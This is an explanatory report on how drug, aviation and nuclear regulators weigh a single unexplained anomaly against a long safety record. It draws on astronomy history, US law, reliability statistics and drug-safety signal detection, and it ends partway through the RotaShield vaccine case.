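# How regulators weigh small unexplained anomalies against a large record of success

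## What regulators decide when a trusted safety model meets an anomaly

Safety regulators approve drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors based on predictions. A company submits trial results or an engineering analysis, and the regulator accepts that the product will cause harm rarely enough. Years of use mostly confirm the prediction, but occasionally a doctor, pilot or plant operator reports something it did not account for. The regulator must then decide, often before anyone knows the cause, whether to let use continue, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision for medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for civil aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for commercial reactors.

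Nineteenth-century astronomers twice faced the same problem with Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, which had about 150 years of successful predictions behind it. No lives were at stake, and both anomalies have since been explained. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers calculated its future path, and the planet strayed from it. *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, 2024) puts the error by 1832 at about 30 arcseconds, less than a hundredth of a degree. By 1846 it was roughly 50 to 100 arcseconds, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016).

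Astronomers proposed several explanations for why Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, suspected that the oldest observations were bad. Others proposed that a comet had struck Uranus, that it had a massive moon, or that a thin medium was slowing it down. New observations ruled out these explanations. They departed from Bouvard's tables soon after he published them, so old errors could not be the whole explanation, and a single comet strike could not account for an orbit that kept changing. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's theory, and he calculated where such a planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest of the Berlin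 Observatory found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position.

Le Verrier then went back to Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was advancing about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He reasoned as he had before and predicted another planet, or a belt of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 an amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, and the press named it Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sighting. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that he had detected a second planet, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012). The discrepancy was due to a fault in Newton's law of gravity, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for it exactly.

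Astronomers could not have told the two cases apart by the size of the error. Both errors came to tens of arcseconds (a loose comparison, since one was a displacement and the other a rate of drift), and the theory survived the larger one. The visible error in Uranus's position also gave little indication of its cause. Neptune's pull alone would have shifted Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds, as Krajnović explains, but a related change in the shape of Uranus's orbit shifted it about 500 the other way, and in the early 1800s the two effects nearly cancelled. Around 1830 the mismatch almost vanished, and an astronomer could reasonably have considered the problem resolved, but it then grew larger than ever.

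The theory's long success didn't help either. Le Verrier had good reason to look for a planet near Mercury, since the same method had led him to Neptune. A further prediction that astronomers could check against the sky settled each case, but regulators often have to act before anyone has devised such a check.

### Four things an anomaly can be

The *safety model* is the calculation, trial evidence or engineering analysis on which an approval rests. An *anomaly* is an observation that the safety model did not predict, or predicted would be far rarer. It is an *unexplained anomaly* until someone has established its cause with confidence. The *record* is the count of past uses and their outcomes, where uses may be doses, flight hours, reactor years or tasks that an AI system has carried out. *Exposure* is the number of uses over which one counts anomalies, and so the denominator of any rate.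 Three cases of liver failure are a rate of one in a thousand among 3,000 patients, but one in a million among three million. The choice of unit also matters. If a part can fail only at take-off, its exposure is the number of take-offs, and a large total of flight hours is little evidence of its safety.

An anomaly can have several explanations. The observation may be false, as Bouvard suspected, and modern examples include a faulty sensor reading or a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. The event may be real but due to chance, as when the patient would have fallen ill without the drug, or when a rare failure that the model allowed for came early. Or the fault may lie in one unit, such as a contaminated batch or a badly assembled engine. The comet theory was an explanation of this kind, since it attributed the anomaly to an accident to one body and left the law of gravity and the list of planets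 unchanged.

The last possibility is a fault in the model, in which case every unit of the same design may share the danger. Some faults undermine more of the model than others. Astronomers corrected their calculation of Uranus's orbit by adding another planet, but for Mercury's they had to replace Newton's law of gravity, which in principle put every other calculation made with that law in question. Similarly, a drug that turns out to be dangerous alongside one other medicine may need only a warning, but if its trials measured the wrong thing, they no longer support its approval.

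### What the law allows, and who has to prove what

The law rarely lets a regulator wait until it knows which of the four it has. The law does specify who must prove what, and the burden of proof shifts at approval.

For medicines, the company bears the initial burden of proof. Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who mostly acts through the FDA, must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell.

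It counts against the applicant during human trials as well. A company may begin a trial 30 days after it submits its plans and safety data, but the FDA may impose a clinical hold at any time. Under the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (an IND is an application to test an investigational new drug), no new volunteers may receive the drug during a hold on a running trial, and those already taking it normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The statutory test is an "unreasonable risk to the safety" of the participants, given their health, their illness and the design of the trial. For the earliest trials, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) uses the wording "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", and it separately allows a hold when the company has supplied too little information for the FDA to assess the risk. An unexplained death can therefore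 stop a trial without proof that the drug caused it. The company may ask in writing for the hold to be lifted, and the FDA must answer with reasons within 30 days. Under a rule in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, the FDA must generally propose termination and let the company respond before it ends the testing programme for good.

Once a drug is on the market, the FDA has to justify withdrawing it. The statute allows withdrawal on safety grounds if experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the evidence behind the approval, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". The second ground suits unexplained anomalies better, because the FDA needs new evidence but need not prove that the drug does harm. It must still offer the company a hearing first, under the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application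 or abbreviated application*, and a hearing takes time. Poor manufacturing, which is closer to a fault in particular units, is a separate ground, and the company gets written notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem.

Regulators have two powers they can use while a case is pending. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2023) lets the FDA respond to new safety information about a drug already on sale by requiring a programme of precautions, if the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The Secretary may also suspend an approval at once if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate that power, so the head of the FDA cannot use it.

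Before approval, the FAA's position is much like the FDA's, in that the applicant must show that a design meets the airworthiness rules. After approval, the FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that can impose inspections, operating limits or repairs on everyone who operates the product. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the same condition probably exists or will develop in others built to the same approved design. This second condition separates a fault in one unit from a fault in the design. If only one aircraft has the problem, FAA staff deal with it by other means, according to a draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*.

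The FAA normally proposes a directive, takes public comments and then makes it final, and a court can overturn the result as arbitrary. An emergency directive skips the proposal and comments. The draft manual reserves it for an immediate risk to safety of flight that cannot wait even for publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. At first the directive binds only the operators who receive it, and the FAA must publish it within 30 days to bind everyone else. Under the manual, if an emergency calls for a quick inspection now and a redesign later, the FAA must justify each separately, and it generally may not use the urgency of the inspection to require the redesign without public comment. To halt a whole fleet, the FAA can also issue an emergency order, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

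Reactor law spells out the burdens in the most detail. An applicant for a licence must show reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. Once the plant is licensed, the eCFR's *Orders* allows the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke the licence because of a violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts it thinks sufficient. The operator can ordinarily contest an order before it takes effect, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful.

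An operator who wants to lift an immediately effective order must present evidence that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order. The commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) confirmed this division of the burden and quoted a licensing board's definition of adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". The staff can therefore win without showing that the danger is more likely than not. The order stays in force throughout the challenge, and even if the presiding officer rules for the operator, the operator must keep complying until the commissioners decide.

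The NRC has a harder task when it wants to add a lasting requirement to a plant it has already approved. Unless the operator consents, the agency must follow its backfit rule, which has long required a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. That test doesn't apply to changes needed for adequate protection of the public.

| | Drugs (FDA) | Civil aircraft (FAA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
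| Burden before approval | Company must show the drug is safe and effective | Applicant must show the design meets airworthiness rules | Applicant must show reasonable assurance of adequate protection |
| Continue | Approval stands unless the agency makes a finding | Certificate stands unless the agency makes a finding | Licence stands unless the agency issues an order |
| Continue with interim measures | Precautions, if new safety information makes them necessary | Directive, if a condition is unsafe and likely in other units | Order changing the licence, on a hazard or other sufficient facts |
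| Halt | Trial: hold for unreasonable risk. Approved drug: suspension for imminent hazard | Emergency directive for immediate risk to flight, or emergency order | Immediately effective order, if public health, safety or interest requires it |
| Withdraw | If unsafe, or no longer shown to be safe | If air safety and the public interest require it | By order revoking the licence |
| Burden after approval | FDA must bring new evidence, but need not prove harm | FAA must find an unsafe condition and the likelihood of others | Staff must show adequate evidence for immediate effect |
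| Main legal text | U.S. Code, title 21, section 355 | eCFR, title 14, part 39 | eCFR, title 10, section 2.202 |

In the table, a *halt* is any order or request that stops use, and an *interim measure* is a restriction, inspection or warning that allows use to continue during an investigation.

None of these tests requires a set number of anomalies or a known cause, and a long clean record does not prevent action under any of them. The drug statute directs the FDA to weigh new evidence together with the old, whereas the aviation and nuclear tests depend on whether a danger exists now. Regulators mostly use their judgment to decide how much the record should count. The FAA has a formula for the risk from an aircraft fault, and the NRC has numerical guidelines for shutting down a reactor, but neither agency bases its decision on the numbers alone. A draft of the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology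 for Transport Category Airplanes* treats the calculation as one factor among several and in some cases allows a directive before anyone calculates the risk. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Integrating Risk Insights into NRC Decisions*, staff likewise consider risk estimates alongside safety margins and layers of backup protection.

### NASA decides for itself

The US space agency, NASA, has faced some of the best-documented anomalies, but it is not a licensing regulator. It accepts risk for its own missions. Government-operated aircraft typically fall outside civil certification rules, according to the FAA's draft manual, and NASA likewise needs no outside licence to launch its own spacecraft. When its engineers report an anomaly, its managers decide whether to fix the fault or fly with the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after a fix or that someone knowingly accepts without one. The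 same organisation sets the schedule, pays for the delay and judges the danger. No statute settles whether the engineers must prove that a flight is unsafe or the managers must prove that it is safe, so the burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it.

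## How much a clean record proves and how much one anomaly takes away

A clean record can only put an upper limit on how often a product fails, whoever has the burden of proof. If a product fails with the same small probability p at each use, independently of the other uses, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, and the largest value left is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean uses, one can be 95% confident that the product fails less than once in a thousand uses. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, so the same claim takes about 4,600 clean uses (Ladkin 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating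 Critical Software*). Nuclear engineers' 59-run rule comes from the same arithmetic, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The record only excludes rates above it.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure in n uses, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. At each of these rates, so few failures would occur only 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 uses therefore raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.6 per thousand, and about 1,700 more clean uses would bring it back. That would be a modest setback if approval relied on the record alone, but regulators usually rely on a safety model that predicts a much lower failure rate than any record could confirm.

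### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

The best-known example is the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to confirm that a system meets the requirement.

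Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking how long a system will keep working. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system and watches it run for t hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. A 50:50 chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

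In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure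 only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Reactor shutdown systems are somewhat like this, and their reliability targets are often lower. Testers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

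A developer's past successes are limited evidence that its next product will work. If a development method has worked on all of its first ten products, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will work on the next. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, modelled a family of similar products and found that even flawless records for the earlier ones raised confidence in a new one only modestly.

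The rest of the confidence has to come from the safety model. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that an assessor who is already fairly confident may need only a feasible amount of testing. That is useful if the earlier confidence is well founded, but the testing then adds little of the final confidence. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks its results could be trusted. They thought that deploying a system under a less stringent requirement should be an openly political decision about acceptable risk.

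### One event and two models

When an approval depends mostly on a safety model, one event can weaken the case for safety far more than the rule of three suggests. Suppose the trusted model predicts one failure per billion uses, while a rival model, in which the engineers overlooked something, predicts one per million. Experts give the rival a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. Bayes's theorem updates those odds by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence under the rival model, divided by its probability under the trusted model.

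The failure multiplies the rival's odds by 1,000, because a failure on any given use is a thousand times more likely if the rival is right. A million uses will almost certainly pass without a failure under the trusted model but have only a 37% chance of doing so under the rival, so each clean million divides the rival's odds by about 2.7. One failure in a million uses therefore multiplies the odds by about 368 overall, raising the rival's probability from 1% to about 79%.

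If the record covers ten million uses and still contains only one event, the clean uses divide the rival's odds by about 22,000. The rival's probability falls to about 0.05%, well below where it started. With these two models, one event offsets the evidence from roughly 6.9 million clean uses.

The trusted model also fits the second case poorly, since it gave only a 1% chance of any failure in ten million uses. The rival did worse because it predicted ten. Regulators seldom have a rival with a known rate, and may suspect only that something is wrong. Suppose the rival's rate could lie anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with equal weight on each tenfold step. One event in a million uses then raises the rival from 1% to about 42%, less than the fixed-rate rival reached, because many of the possible rates fit the evidence badly. One event in ten million uses still raises it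 from 1% to about 7%, because some of the rates in that range fit well. A long record can therefore nearly eliminate a particular rival and still leave a general suspicion stronger than it was. After one event in ten million uses, even a rival chosen afterwards to fit perfectly, with a rate of exactly one in ten million, would rise from 1% to only 27%.

These results depend heavily on the starting 1%, which is a judgment. If experts had given the rival model one chance in 10,000, a single event in a million uses would have raised its probability to less than 4%. The results also hold only if the event really happened and the product caused it. If false or coincidental reports occur once in ten million uses under either model, the rival's probability again ends at about 4%, because the report could then occur even if the trusted model were correct.

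### Testing again after a fix

When engineers find and fix the cause of an anomaly, the regulator must decide how much testing the repaired product needs. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Starting from a uniform prior, in which every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, they found that 4,602 demands without a failure were enough.

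The regulator's idea was to restart the count at zero after each failure and fix, and to require the same test again. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it seems. Software that failed on its first demand would face the same test as software nobody had tried. A developer who kept resubmitting a poor system would eventually pass by luck.

Littlewood and Wright's first alternative counts every demand, before and after the fix. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,635. If the software failed on the first demand, it must handle 6,634 more without failing. If it failed on the 1,000th, it must handle 5,635 more, and if it failed on the 4,602nd, only 2,033 more, which is less than half the original test.

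Their second alternative, which they prefer for safety-critical systems, expresses the target as a prediction that the software has about a 99% chance of getting through its next 46 demands without failure. Again, 4,602 clean demands are enough at the start, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. This is because, with a uniform prior, the expected failure probability after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles this probability, and the number of demands must roughly double to bring it back down. If the software fails on the 4,602nd demand, it must get through another 4,627 without failure.

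| Failures so far | 95% upper bound after n uses | Total demands, first rule (bound) | Total demands, second rule (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Neither rule gives credit for the repair, and Littlewood and Wright admit that neither allows for a repair that makes things worse. In a later paper, Littlewood treats this as the most serious objection to relying on the earlier record, because a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount and the earlier record can't show whether the fix was bad. He concludes that the cautious course is to treat the repaired software as new and count only what it has done since. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, nuclear protection software has to start again from scratch after a failure. The prediction rule also starts a new count,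 which protects against a bad repair, and it always requires a clean run longer than the original 4,602 demands, which protects against a bad product.

The uniform prior is a weakness in both rules because it assumes a 50% chance that the system fails more often than it works. No engineer believes that of a reactor's shutdown software. Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such arbitrary choices. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and then calculates with the most pessimistic prior consistent with them, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

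A single failure can sharply reduce the confidence this method gives. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, believes that nothing so complex could fail less than once in a million, and assumes nothing else about its failure rate. After 4,602 demands without a failure, even the most pessimistic prior consistent with these beliefs gives 99.8% confidence that the system meets the target of one failure in 1,000 demands. With one failure among those demands, the figure falls to about 47%. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow a prior under which a good system would almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the system is bad.

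Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, showed how to find the worst-case chance that software will handle its next m demands after any number of past failures. They stress that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so an assessor can't calculate a single cautious answer and use it for every claim.

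### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An approval can overstate safety before any anomaly appears. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster, the figure is really the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

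P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which is a thousand times the risk the expert calculated. Reducing the calculated risk further would barely change the total.

Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is generous. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main example is the safety case for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance of a particular danger below two in a billion per year. The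 argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument contained a flaw.

The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, when nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger. The earlier confidence was still misplaced, because nobody knew that in advance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same complaint about a physicist who spoke of collider risks below one in 10⁴⁰, even though the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

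One objection is that this reasoning could block any approval, since every safety case might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it doesn't help much with a new drug or reactor, for which engineers can name several plausible ways to cause harm. Sandberg (2008), in a blog post, conceded that for global catastrophes there was no longer a rational way to tell which tiny risks one can ignore. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, also calls the objection reasonable and would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that doing nothing is also an option with consequences.

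The reply is weaker than it looks for ordinary products, because a regulator can reduce the chance of a hidden flaw, for example by getting a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued first that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They then argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown their effects. Finally, they argued that dangerous black holes would have destroyed certain stars that still exist. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, but they still wanted more analysis before anyone relied on them.

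A clean record is also a check on the safety model, because the rule of three applies to failures from every cause, including mistakes in the model. After 300 million clean uses, the total failure rate is below about one in 100 million, even if the engineers' reasoning was wrong. The argument from model error is therefore strongest before a product has seen much use, and for disasters so large that a record of them is impossible. It favours introducing a product gradually over refusing it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one such scheme for self-driving cars, in which a small early deployment limits the harm and each safe period justifies a somewhat larger deployment.

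### When to halt

How much a tiny probability of harm matters depends on how bad the harm would be. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire does not. A regulator can apply the same reasoning while investigating an anomaly. It should halt use if the harm it expects during the investigation exceeds the benefit people would lose by stopping.

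The expected harm is the number of uses in that period, multiplied by the estimated failure rate and the harm from each failure. The estimated rate should be the average of the competing models' rates, weighted by each model's probability. Suppose people use the product a million times a month and each failure kills one person. After one event in a million uses, the rival model has a 79% probability, and delaying a halt by a month would lead to about 0.79 expected deaths. The regulator should halt use unless the product saves more lives than that each month. After one event in ten million uses, the expected deaths fall to 0.0015 a month, or about 0.008 if the rival's rate is unknown, so even a small benefit justifies continued use.

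The rule doesn't require the rival to be more likely than not. If each failure killed 100 people, as an airliner crash might, a 7% probability of the unknown rival would mean about 0.8 expected deaths a month. This is Price's principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be for us to take it seriously.

The benefit lost by stopping depends on what people would use instead. When US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021, for example, Americans could still get two others.

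A temporary halt can also be worthwhile because the regulator may learn something that changes its decision. Suppose the product in the first example saves 0.5 lives a month and would stay on sale for ten years, and a one-month investigation would establish which model is right. If the regulator had to decide today for all ten years, it should withdraw the product, since the expected harm is greater than the benefit. But there is a 21% chance that the trusted model is right, and withdrawal would then lose ten years of benefit. Halting for a month and then deciding saves about 12 or 13 more lives on average than withdrawing at once. This advantage disappears if no investigation could change the decision.

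A halt also stops the record from growing. If only further use can tell the two models apart, the regulator has to weigh what it would learn against the deaths that might occur in the meantime. Laboratory work, inspections of existing units and searches of old reports don't carry this risk. An interim restriction sometimes does better than either a halt or unrestricted use. In the same example, a restriction that removed 90% of the risk and only 10% of the benefit would save a net 0.37 or so lives a month, whereas unrestricted use would lose a net 0.29 or so.

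### The assumptions that fail most often

Every calculation so far assumes that uses are independent. Ten thousand nearly identical tests provide much less evidence than ten thousand varied ones. If uses come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, the effective record is a tenth as long and the upper bound ten times as high. Reactor shutdown software comes close to independence because operators reset it after each demand. Ladkin contrasts it with a computer operating system, which carries information from one moment to the next and may be microseconds from an inevitable failure. Salako and Zhao found that even small departures from independence can change a cautious assessment substantially, as Salako and Muhammad summarise in their 2025 paper.

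The next assumption is that conditions stay the same. Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example of a system that passed 3,000 tests in five categories, which gives a 95% upper bound of about one failure in 1,000 demands. One rare category made up only six of the tests. If that category grows from 0.2% of real demands to about 10%, the bound rises roughly fortyfold, to one in 25, although the software hasn't changed and has never failed. Another 300 tests in that category would have kept the increase to a little over twofold. Sometimes nobody knows which conditions matter. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

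Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that someone notices and reports every failure. If only one in ten reaches the regulator, a record with no reports supports a bound of 30/n instead. Logs that don't record the type of failure can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, and that can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real hazard. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad show that even when an assessor interprets such a log cautiously, the resulting claim can still be dangerously optimistic.

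## Telling a drug side effect from chance

Drug regulators almost never have a complete count of a drug's side effects. Once a drug is on sale, they rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes an illness that followed treatment but may not have been caused by it. For vaccines, the main American system is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

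Doctors are most likely to report an illness that is serious, begins soon after a dose or has been in the news. The number of reports can therefore be far lower than the number of cases, or can rise when the risk hasn't changed. In drug safety, a *signal* is a reported association strong enough to investigate but not yet shown to be causal. Statisticians use several methods to find signals, and under-reporting and publicity affect each method differently.

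### Four ways to look for a signal

The simplest method needs no information about how many people took the drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular illness with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of the drug's reports that mention the illness, b is the number that don't, and c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. Suppose 10 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the PRR is 5. Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed the usual thresholds in 2001: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. When they applied these to British reports for 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals.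 About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further study.

A PRR of 5 does not mean that patients face five times the usual risk. If doctors report only a tenth of all illnesses, whatever the drug or illness, the missing reports cancel out and the ratio stays the same, but publicity can distort it. If a news story prompts 20 more reports of liver failure, the PRR rises to nearly 14. If the story instead prompts 800 reports of nausea, liver failure falls to 1% of the drug's reports and the signal disappears.

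The PRR is also unstable when counts are small. One report of a very rare illness can produce an enormous ratio for a drug, and a database with thousands of drugs and illnesses contains many pairs like this. Bayesian shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each ratio towards 1, most strongly where there is little data. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the World Health Organization's database of reports, adds a half to both the observed and the expected count before dividing the first by the second. The expected count is the number of reports there would be if the drug and the illness were unrelated. Analysts treat the pair as a possible signal if the lower end of a 95% interval around the result is above 1.

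| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

One report isn't enough here, but three are about as convincing as 100 reports of a common illness at twice the expected number. Under-reporting delays detection. If only a third of all reports had arrived, the second row would look like the first. Shrinkage doesn't protect against the effects of publicity. When a news story prompts many reports, the ratio rises and the interval narrows, so a false signal looks more certain.

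If regulators know roughly how many people took the drug, they can compare the observed number of cases with the number they would expect by chance. The expected number is the background rate of the illness multiplied by the number of doses and the length of the period after each dose in which cases are counted. Because the background rate usually comes from hospital records, which are fairly complete, under-reporting lowers the observed count but not the expected one. A count close to the expected number is therefore weak evidence of safety. Publicity increases reporting, and can push the observed count above the expected one even for a harmless drug.

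Regulators also want to check the data repeatedly, because they don't want to wait years for an answer. If they apply an ordinary 5% significance test five times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with 20 looks it is about 25%. Sequential tests set a higher threshold to keep the overall chance at 5%. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors the medical records of several large health systems, has used one called the maximized sequential probability ratio test. After each look, analysts calculate

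LLR = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

where O is the observed number of cases and E the expected number, provided that O is larger. If they plan to stop once the expected number reaches 10, they raise an alarm when the result exceeds about 3.5. That takes five cases when they expect one, or 20 when they expect ten. With a single look at the end, four and 16 would have been enough, so the freedom to look often costs a few extra cases.

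Medical records largely avoid the problem of voluntary reporting, although they arrive late and publicity can still lead doctors to diagnose more cases. They also cover fewer people, so a health system with 10,000 vaccinated children may have no cases of a condition that affects one child in 20,000.

### RotaShield and the number expected by chance

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By 7 July 1999, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds inside another and blocks it. Eight needed surgery to release the bowel and another had 18 centimetres of it removed, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. All 15 recovered.

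Before the vaccine, New York State hospitals admitted about 51 of every 100,000 infants under one for intussusception each year. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses by 1 June. At that rate, about 15 cases would have occurred in the week after a dose even without any effect from the vaccine, and the CDC put the range at 14 to 16. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by that date, so on this comparison alone, the vaccine looked slightly protective.

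The timing was more worrying. Of the 15 infants, 12 had become ill within a week of a dose. Doctors are more likely to report illnesses that begin soon after vaccination, so even a harmless vaccine would produce some clustering in the reports. But none of the 12 became ill in the first two days, when doctors would have had strong reason to suspect the vaccine. If onsets were spread evenly over days one to seven, the chance that all 12 would fall on day three or later would be about 2%. That is only suggestive, because nobody had specified the pattern in advance.

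The CDC also had reason to suspect that the vaccine could cause intussusception. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed it, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference was not statistically significant, but three of the five had become ill six or seven days after a dose. The vaccine's label therefore listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the CDC's advisers had asked for monitoring.

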